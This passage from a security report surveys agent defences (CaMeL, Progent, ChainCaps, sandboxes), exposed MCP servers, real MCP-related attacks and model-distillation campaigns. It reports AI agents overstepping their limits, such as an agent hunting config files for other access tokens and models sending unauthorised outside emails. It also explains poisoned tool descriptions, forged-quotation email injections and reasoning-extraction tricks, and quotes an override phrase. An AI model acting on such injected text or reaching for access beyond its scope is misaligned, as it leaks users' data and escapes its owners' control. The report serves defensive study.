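In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL.

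All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent put text from a web page into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner can't read, and no attack succeeded against it.

These tests used no data policies, so they show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks what a value reveals through its effect on which step runs next, reduced the rate to 0%. According to the paper, complete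 policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

CaMeL also prevents agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence.

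CaMeL gives much less protection against tool poisoning than against hidden instructions in emails. It treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the planner reads them before it writes its program. A poisoned description could make the planner include a harmful step, and only a data policy could then stop it. CaMeL's data tags can also be wrong if a tool is malicious. Aun and colleagues built a tool that kept data from one call and returned it in a later reply, and CaMeL labelled that reply as public.

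### Progent: rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against rules written for the current task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

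A separate logic solver compares each proposed list of permissions with the current one. If the new list only removes permissions, it takes effect immediately. If it would allow any additional call, it needs approval from the user or a preset rule. An injected instruction can mislead the model that writes the rules, but it can't enlarge the agent's permissions without that approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

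On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. It had little effect on ordinary tasks in either benchmark. These figures assume a careless user who approves every change to the rules. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defences against a program that keeps rewriting its injections according to whether they work. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Rewritten injections did no better than fixed ones in that test, probably because Progent doesn't judge how an instruction is worded. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models, agents also completed the fewest tasks with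 it.

Progent did much worse when the user left more decisions to the agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, adding Progent reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed when there was no attack from 46.7% to 6.7%, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 36.7% to 1.7%. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" doesn't name the tools the agent will need, so rules based on the request often allow the agent only to read. The user can approve more permissions as the task goes on, but the permission the task needs and the one the attacker wants may both be based on the same untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the mechanism for updating the rules may relax them when a tool result contains an attack.

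### ChainCaps: authority that only shrinks

A rule for each call can miss harm that arises from a series of calls. An agent may have permission to read a salary spreadsheet, to summarise text and to send email, although nobody intended it to email a summary of the salaries. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a budget to every piece of data, which is the set of places where it may still go. When a tool combines several inputs, its output keeps only the destinations that all the inputs and the tool itself allow:

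```
budget(output) = budget(tool) ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ budget(input n)

Salary spreadsheet:       {display}
Public news article:      {display, email}
Summarising tool:         {display, email}
Summary of both:          {display}
```

The agent can show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps blocks the agent from emailing it. Further rewording or translation can't restore the missing permission. To send the summary, the agent needs a signed, single-use exemption for that transfer.

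ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. It can't determine which words in the context led the model to write an argument, so it applies the strictest budget attached to anything the model has read. This also blocks legitimate work. In a set of difficult but harmless scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 45%, and it fell to 20% when the proxy reset the context's budget between tasks.

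The researchers tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25.2% and 67.8%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks with ChainCaps in place. Most of the remaining failures involved scripts and shell commands, which can move data without the proxy detecting it.

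ChainCaps's results depend on its manifests, the files that state where each source's data may go and what each tool does. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked every attack, those written with a checklist blocked 90.9%, and naive ones blocked 27.3% and prevented half of the legitimate tasks. ChainCaps gives no guarantee against a malicious server that hides what its tool does, so someone other than the server's author has to write or check the manifest.

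### A policy against a poisoned email tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the minutes of Friday's meeting to Nina. The email tool's description contains an instruction to send a blind copy of every message to an "archive" address and to include the user's contacts. A short policy in Progent's style could look like this:

```
allow  read_file    when path == "minutes-friday.txt"
allow  send_email   when to == "nina@example.com" and bcc == ""
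block  everything else
```

| Call written by the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `minutes-friday.txt` | Allowed |
| Read `contacts.csv` | Blocked |
| Email Nina, with a blind copy to the archive address | Blocked |
| Email Nina, with no copy | Allowed |

Without the condition on `bcc`, the rule would check only the `to` field and would allow the call with the blind copy. The policy also has no condition on the body of the message, so it wouldn't stop the agent from adding confidential text from its context, but that text could reach only Nina.

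A model that writes such rules normally reads the list of available tools, including the poisoned description, and might treat the archive address as a legitimate requirement. Shi and colleagues assume that the model sees only trusted text when it writes the rules. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A person or a program that hasn't read the poisoned description could write the rules more safely.

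No version of this policy can control the email tool's own code. An attacker who runs the tool's server receives the minutes through the permitted call and can copy them anywhere. The policy protects the contacts, which the agent never reads, but not the data that the agent must send to the tool to complete the user's task.

### What the credential allows

The policy above stops working if the agent bypasses the host, for example by contacting the email service from a shell. A credential's scope still applies there, because the service checks it wherever the request comes from. A token that can only read mail cannot send it, even if a poisoned description has taken over the agent. The scope doesn't prevent misuse within its limits, so a token that can send mail to Nina can usually send it to anyone.

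A narrow scope helps only if the agent can't get a broader credential. Anthropic describes a case with no attacker in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment settings for other access tokens.

The web version of Claude Code avoids this by keeping the user's GitHub credentials out of the agent's environment and giving the agent a limited credential that works only with a proxy. Anthropic explains that the proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then adds the real token. The proxy can therefore enforce a narrower limit than the token's scope, and a stolen copy of the agent's credential doesn't give direct access to GitHub.

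### Sandboxes and outbound filters

A sandbox restricts a program through the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only in the working directory and sends their network traffic through a proxy that allows only approved domains. These restrictions also apply to any program a command starts, so they are much harder to avoid than a rule that checks a command's text.

The sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. If it restricts only files, an agent can still send out anything it can read. If it restricts only the network, an agent may be able to change system files and escape from the sandbox.

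A sandbox restricts only the programs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its documentation warns that MCP servers and the built-in file tools still run directly on the user's machine. A malicious local server could therefore read the user's SSH keys even when every shell command is sandboxed. To contain the server, the user has to sandbox it too or run the whole agent in a sandbox. Neither option restricts what a remote server does with the data it receives.

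Outbound filters block traffic by its destination address, so an attacker may be able to send data out through an address that the user needs. For example, an agent that can reach GitHub to publish its owner's code can also reach a repository that anyone can read. Aun and colleagues tested a filter that allowed only approved addresses against 91 variants of a malicious tool. The filter stopped all 71 variants that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that hid the data in requests to a permitted service.

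The researchers' own defence, germline execution, limits the data each copy of a tool holds instead of where it can connect. It keeps one process of the tool that has never received user data and starts disposable copies of it for each call, to stop data carrying over from earlier calls. The researchers detected no leak in 153 attack runs. Under the other defences and a reduced version of their own, between 5.9% and 74.5% of runs leaked data. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

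The guarantee holds only if the labels for who may see each item are correct, and it covers only the disclosure of data. A tool could still send a harmful command, such as one to delete the invoice, to a service it is allowed to use.

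## How exposed are deployed servers, and what attacks have happened?

Strangers can reach thousands of MCP servers over the internet, and attackers have used MCP software to steal email, spread malware and break into companies. None of the well-documented attacks is known to have relied on a poisoned tool description.

The evidence comes from scans of public servers, studies of published code and registry entries, and reports of attacks. A scan can show that a server responds to requests from anyone, but usually not whether its tools work or give access to anything valuable. A code study can find flaws in a program without showing that anyone runs it. Attack reports document real harm, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed and disclosed.

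### Scans of public servers

Censys, a company that maps computers on the internet, began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its probe connects as an ordinary client would and requests a list of what the server offers, but never calls a tool. Within four days it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000, though much of the increase probably came from the new scanner still finding existing servers.

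These are counts of services, not organisations, and a single address hosted 177 of them. Censys sorted the services by their tools' names and found 1,056 that offered to query databases and 687 that offered control of a computer, for example by running commands. But a tool called `run_command` may not run anything, or may ask for a password when called. One server that seemed to expose a company's production database settings was most likely a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. Another, named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", had descriptions that closely matched published demonstrations by Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits, and Censys took it for a constructed example.

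Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, estimated the share of servers that require a login. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied as MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one mistake.

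Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database. Its operator had left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the leak to the company.

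An exposed server is not necessarily exploitable. A public weather service may be open on purpose, and a stranger who calls it gets only a forecast. But a server that requires a login can still be vulnerable if its login process is faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The sample was not typical, though. The team had excluded servers that required manual registration, and later 316 that it could not test because of strict company access controls.

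In July 2026, Padilla went further and called the tools with test inputs (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Padilla found 640 working servers, tested 414 and, after checking the results by hand, reported 68 vulnerabilities. In one case, Padilla asked a tool to fetch an internal address that cloud providers use to hand out credentials. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests the server tried to reach the address.

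Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of those used a fixed token or key instead. The one scan that counted servers needing no credentials at all found 106 of 464 (22.8%). The study also lists 47 servers under "tool poisoning", but this is not a count of attackers. The category includes servers whose tool definitions changed without notice between two requests, which an honest developer's update could also cause.

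Such counts also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla reached in one scan, 193 (41.6%) did not respond three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments.

Earlier scans found far fewer open servers. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 492 without authentication or encryption, and SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that another company, Bitsight, found roughly 1,000 without authorization in December 2025. Each company searched in its own way and counted something slightly different, so these totals can't be used to measure growth. Trend Micro's follow-up, *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*, gives better evidence of growth, reporting that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled within months.

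None of these scans covers local servers, which don't accept connections from the internet.

### Flaws in published code and registries

Studies of published code do cover local servers. Li and Gao collected the most registry entries, 67,057 from six registries in June and July 2025. The number of distinct servers is lower because some entries link to the same code.

Li and Gao built a program that looks for places where a tool's argument reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without any check. It flagged 833 servers in four of the registries. The program could not analyse all 67,057 entries, so the paper bases its rates on the 31,058 successful tool extractions. These rates run from 1.2% in one registry to 4.4% in another, and the overall rate works out to about 2.7%. The researchers inspected 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37.

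The same program found suspicious tool descriptions in only 18 servers. Most were proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable server made for teaching. Five had descriptions that directed the model to another tool, such as one for marking an email as handled, which Li and Gao treated as a risk that the model would call the wrong tool. They did not identify any of the 18 as a real attack. But the program searched for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for tags meant to draw attention, so it would have missed a malicious description written to sound ordinary.

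A threat survey by Hou and colleagues, sometimes cited alongside such studies, classifies possible attacks, but Padilla points out that it contains no measurements of deployed systems. It therefore cannot show what percentage of servers are vulnerable or poisoned.

Many registries only link to code stored on GitHub. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, an attacker can register the same name after 90 days and recreate the server's repository, and the registry will then send users to the attacker's code. Li and Gao found 212 entries open to this. Another 304 pointed to accounts whose owners had changed their names. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but only until someone else claims the old name. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the 52,539 entries in the four registries. The study did not report that anyone had hijacked an entry.

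Some developers had also accidentally published their GitHub access tokens in setup examples on the registry mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used the working tokens to insert poisoned descriptions into legitimate servers. When the researchers later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

More than a year after Li and Gao's survey, registries still had similar problems. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 listed servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some listings used expired domains, which a new owner could register.

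Users can also confuse packages with similar names. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be honest, but a user cannot tell from the name which package is official.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, an attacker exploited this confusion. Postmark, an email service, kept its official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. A developer using the name "phanpak" copied the official code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September.

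The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email sent through the package, including invoices and password resets.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, nothing else changed in that version. The agent wrote a normal call with the correct recipient and the server added the extra address afterwards, so the attack did not have to deceive the model. A user who read the permission prompt carefully would have seen nothing wrong. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have kept the new line out, but pinning the tool's definition would not have helped.

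Koi's monitoring software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then found the line. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Installed copies continued to forward email. On 26 September, the package entered a public database of malicious software as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Postmark's *Security Alert* confirmed that Postmark had no connection with the package.

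Nobody knows how many people were affected. Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

```
1,500 downloads × 0.20     =     300 organisations
300 × 10 to 50 emails      =   3,000 to 15,000 emails a day
```

Only the first number is a measurement. Paubox counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, and one user or automated system may account for several. Koi also warns of tools that users come to trust over months before the tools turn malicious, but this package had been public for only two days when it did, if ThaiCERT's dates are right.

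### Fake servers that install malware

In 2026, criminals used the popularity of MCP to spread ordinary malware. Straiker, a security company, found a malicious copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, in legitimate MCP registries. The copy installed software that steals passwords, and the attackers had set up a network of fake GitHub accounts around it.

Island, which makes a web browser for companies, traced the same malware family, SmartLoader, to about 7,600 GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or agent skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. These appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues, where an agent searching for a new tool could find them as easily as a person. *FakeGit Malware* (Blake, 2026) reports more than 14 million download events for the operation's files. This figure covers the whole operation, not just the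 fake MCP servers, and it counts downloads rather than victims, so the number of victims is unknown.

Fake packages have continued to appear on npm. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one from June that imitated the official server for the Postgres database. Its installation script sent information about the user's computer to an outside address, so the attack began before any host started the server.

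The most recent campaign came to light in late November. The security company Apiiro found two GitHub projects that offered to let an agent check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the server downloaded a password stealer and a clipboard hijacker as soon as the host started it. A clipboard hijacker replaces a copied wallet address with the attacker's, so the victim sends the funds to the attacker. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the malware targeted Windows.

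The attackers' 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, which makes this one of the few cases with a measured loss. Some of the money may have come from people infected in another way. Approval prompts gave no protection because the malware could run without a tool call.

### Break-ins through companies' own servers

Other attackers targeted MCP servers that companies run for their customers or staff. Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server that connected customers' AI assistants to its management system. According to the company's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*), an attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then registered an account on 27 October and exploited the flaw within minutes. The flaw let the attacker read session tokens, which keep users logged in. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and shut the server down. It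 counted 56 compromised customer projects. A second attack followed on the night before 12 November.

Mittwald's managing director said the attacker appeared to have used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company gave no other evidence, and a conventional script can work just as fast. It was also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in an open-source MCP library that other companies may use.

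Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, had an MCP server in its development environment with no authentication and with administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that the attacker later used stolen machine credentials to reach parts of the live system and query a production database, which may have exposed customers' names and email addresses. The breach was close to what Censys had worried about in the spring, a carelessly secured server inside a large organisation somewhere among thousands of hobby projects.

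On 2 September 2026, the US government added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) describes it as the first MCP flaw listed there. The flaw was in LiteLLM, a program that many developers use as a gateway to language models. Its MCP endpoint could substitute an empty identity during a login check and let the request through. A listing confirms that real attacks have occurred, but not how many succeeded or who the targets were.

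The cloud security company Wiz set up decoy servers, known as honeypots, and observed real attacks on them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders tried to run commands, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, and that some used prompt injection. Because the targets were decoys, the results do not show how often attacks on working servers succeed.

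### Microsoft's report on poisoned descriptions

The main claim that attackers have used poisoned descriptions in practice comes from Microsoft (2026). In a June report, its incident response team describes an attack on a finance department's agent. The agent can read the company's email and its list of approved vendors. It checks bank details through an outside MCP server, which the department has approved without a separate security review.

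A developer then changes the description of the outside server's tool but leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged. The new text contains an instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the agent's next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. Later, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent sends the invoice summary to the server, which returns a believable answer and forwards the data to the attacker. This may not trigger an alert under default settings, because the agent used an approved tool and the analyst's permissions.

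This is an illustration, not an account of a particular break-in. Microsoft writes that the pattern reflects techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but does not say how many cases there were or name any affected organisation. It is also unclear whether the agents belonged to victims or testers, and whether any data leaked. Microsoft is in a good position to see such attacks, so its statement is some evidence that they happen, but outsiders cannot check it.

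Its main advice is to treat a change to a tool's description like a change to the agent's system prompt, with a review before it takes effect.

### Why demonstrations outnumber confirmed attacks

The cases differ most clearly in what the attacker exploited:

| Case | Type | What gave access |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | Researchers' demonstration | Instructions in a public issue |
| WhatsApp, April 2025 | Researchers' demonstration | A poisoned tool description |
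| Open customer database | Accidental leak | Missing authentication |
| `postmark-mcp` | Malicious attack | Code in a server package |
| Fake servers on GitHub and npm | Malicious attacks | Malware in downloaded software |
| Mittwald | Malicious attack | A flaw in the company's server |
| Chainstack | Malicious attack | Missing authentication and broad rights |
| LiteLLM | Malicious attacks | A faulty login check |
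| Microsoft's finance agent | Illustrative scenario, with real use claimed | A poisoned tool description |

The best-supported explanation is that criminals have easier methods. A malicious local server already runs with the user's rights, so a poisoned description would only add a step that might fail. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, some models almost never followed instructions in poisoned descriptions, and the attacker often cannot choose the model. The fake cryptocurrency servers did not depend on the model following such instructions.

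This reasoning is weaker for remote servers, whose operators may need a poisoned description to reach data from other services. But an operator who wants only the data that users already send can copy it without injection, as the developer of `postmark-mcp` did.

Poor logging probably hides some attacks. Malware leaves files that security software can find, and Koi's monitoring caught `postmark-mcp` through a change in its behaviour. A successful attack through a poisoned description, however, looks like a valid call from a real user to an approved server. An investigator needs the exact description the model received and the arguments of the call to recognise it as theft. The NSA found that many implementers log little or nothing, and Microsoft's tools can connect the events only if the customer has set up the server's logs and forwarded them.

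Companies may also choose not to disclose attacks they detect. Mittwald and Chainstack had customers to warn, but a company that lost only its own invoices might have no such reason to publish. Microsoft's report describes a technique in detail without naming the affected organisations.

Li and Gao's search of public registries comes closest to an independent check, and its result is consistent with such attacks being rare in mid-2025. The search could not detect subtle wording, descriptions generated when a server starts, or text that a remote server sends only to chosen users. Attackers could also shift toward working through the model if more hosts put local servers in sandboxes, because they would then gain less from installing malware.

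## How does this threat compare with prompt injection and model extraction?

Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, because it works through text that misleads the model. Stolen tokens and over-broad permissions are faults in ordinary software or its configuration, not injection. Model extraction, which copies a model through its answers, differs from both because the attacker is usually a customer of the company that runs the model, and that company bears most of the loss.

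### Where tool poisoning belongs

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines tool poisoning as indirect prompt injection through a tool's metadata. A thief who already has a token can use it without misleading a model. A poisoned description can make an agent give a token away, but the injection and the later misuse of the token are separate steps that need separate defences.

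Some attacks on tool definitions don't fit the usual idea of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. In CyberArk's last test, the definition contained no instruction, and a parameter's name alone made the model hand over a key. A description that calls its tool the best in the world is also only an advertisement. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the usual idea of injection is itself the problem. Agents are supposed to act on instructions from many sources, and a tool description exists to tell the model what to do with the tool.

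They propose a different test, based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Whether an action is appropriate depends on who requested it, who receives the result, whose data or interests it affects, what kind of data or action it involves, and what authority permits it. An attack misrepresents one of these facts. In the WhatsApp demonstration, for example, the poisoned description misrepresented the recipient by presenting the attacker's number as a relay.

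There are good reasons to treat the tool layer as a separate threat. A poisoned description reaches the model before the user has asked for anything, whereas a malicious email affects only the agents that read it. The host supplies the description again in every new session, and one server can send it to all its users. Shaikh and Montaruli also stress that the text arrives in standard fields that every framework handles in the same way, so an attacker doesn't have to guess how an agent will process it. Defenders benefit too, because a list of tools is short and, unlike future emails, available in advance, so a host can pin it and a reviewer can compare it with the code.

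Malicious tool descriptions and prompt injection may share a root cause, but resistance to one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. The argument against separate categories is that the model reads everything as one stream of text, and a model that could reliably tell whose instructions to follow would resist both attacks. In MCP Security Bench, however, GPT-5 followed almost half of the instructions in tool descriptions and almost none of those in tool results that impersonated the user. CaMeL keeps instructions in emails away from its planner but lets the planner read every tool description. A developer who tests an agent only with malicious emails could therefore miss a serious weakness.

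Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tested seven clients, all but one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the same attacks had different outcomes in different clients. Five of the seven did not check tool definitions for suspicious content. The tests show that the client matters, but they varied the model too little to show which matters more. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both models and frameworks, and found much larger differences between models than between frameworks.

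### How often ordinary prompt injection works

Success rates for ordinary prompt injection vary as widely as those for tool poisoning. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks almost never succeeded against Anthropic's latest models but succeeded about a fifth of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured both a low and a very high success rate on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by changing only how the attacker wrote the emails.

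The researchers targeted an email assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send a reply anyway. Emails that only claimed the assistant had permission worked 0.67% of the time. The researchers then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. This method succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

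The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The assistant treated the quotation as its user's instruction, although it had flagged a plainer version of the same email as an injection. The best emails also worked on models they had not been written for. Gemini 3 Pro sent a reply in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

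These rates overstate the danger because the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless confirmation. Newer models may also resist these attacks better.

Existing defences did badly on this kind of email. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the user had not authorised a reply, SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. Both models resisted all 4,300 injections in an older collection, so the training had not made SecAlign generally obedient. The researchers suggest that SecAlign had learned to ignore the typical wording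 of an injection without learning to judge whether the user had authorised the action.

Agents also exceeded their authority when nobody was attacking them. In another test, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that outside emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A clear instruction from the user therefore takes little effort and helps prevent such mistakes, though an attacker can get around it with the forged-quotation attack.

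### Learning a copy from a model's answers

Model extraction usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and adjusts the student until it finds the remaining answers likely. For *N* saved pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training reduces this quantity:

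```
loss = −(1/N) × [ log p(y1 | x1) + log p(y2 | x2) + ... + log p(yN | xN) ]
```

Here *p(y | x)* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on the number of answers and the computing power available for training.

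AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an attack when someone does it without the developer's permission, usually in breach of the terms of service.

Attackers particularly want the teacher model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, because it shows the student model the steps as well as the result. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which students trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. Companies therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and much of their contest with attackers is over extracting it.

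### Recovering part of a model exactly

Distillation produces an imitation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues instead recovered some of a commercial model's actual weights. Their attack exploits the last step of a language model, in which it multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

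```
scores = W × internal state

W:               vocabulary size × h  (for example, 50,000 × 1,024)
internal state:  h numbers
```

A full list of scores has tens of thousands of entries, but the model computes all of them from only *h* numbers. If an attacker collects more than *h* such lists, the extra ones are combinations of the others. The attacker can therefore find *h*, the model's internal width, by counting the independent lists. With the same calculation, the attacker can recover the matrix *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

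For less than $20, the researchers recovered this matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. The companies' APIs didn't return complete lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using features that let customers adjust and view the scores of individual tokens. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after the researchers warned them.

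The attack recovers only one layer of the model, which is far from a working copy. The copying campaigns companies reported in 2026 used distillation instead.

### The copying campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these totals:

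| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges. The periods differ, so the totals are a poor measure of intensity. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active for all three months. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) gives an earlier count for Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, taken from Anthropic's letter to US senators.

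Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that create accounts with false identities and stolen cards or access keys. Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a subtler method that relied on a reference to the hidden reasoning, which Claude's API returned so that a later request could continue from it. They saved the reference, submitted it in a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

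OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a similar attack. The operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning; they did not break its encryption or enter a database. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) puts the number of accounts at more than 15,000. Google described a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

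The scale of this traffic is easier to establish than who was behind it or how much they gained. Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI linked part of its campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI support the general charge, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy.

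*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common industry technique and Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the claims about fake accounts and stolen keys.

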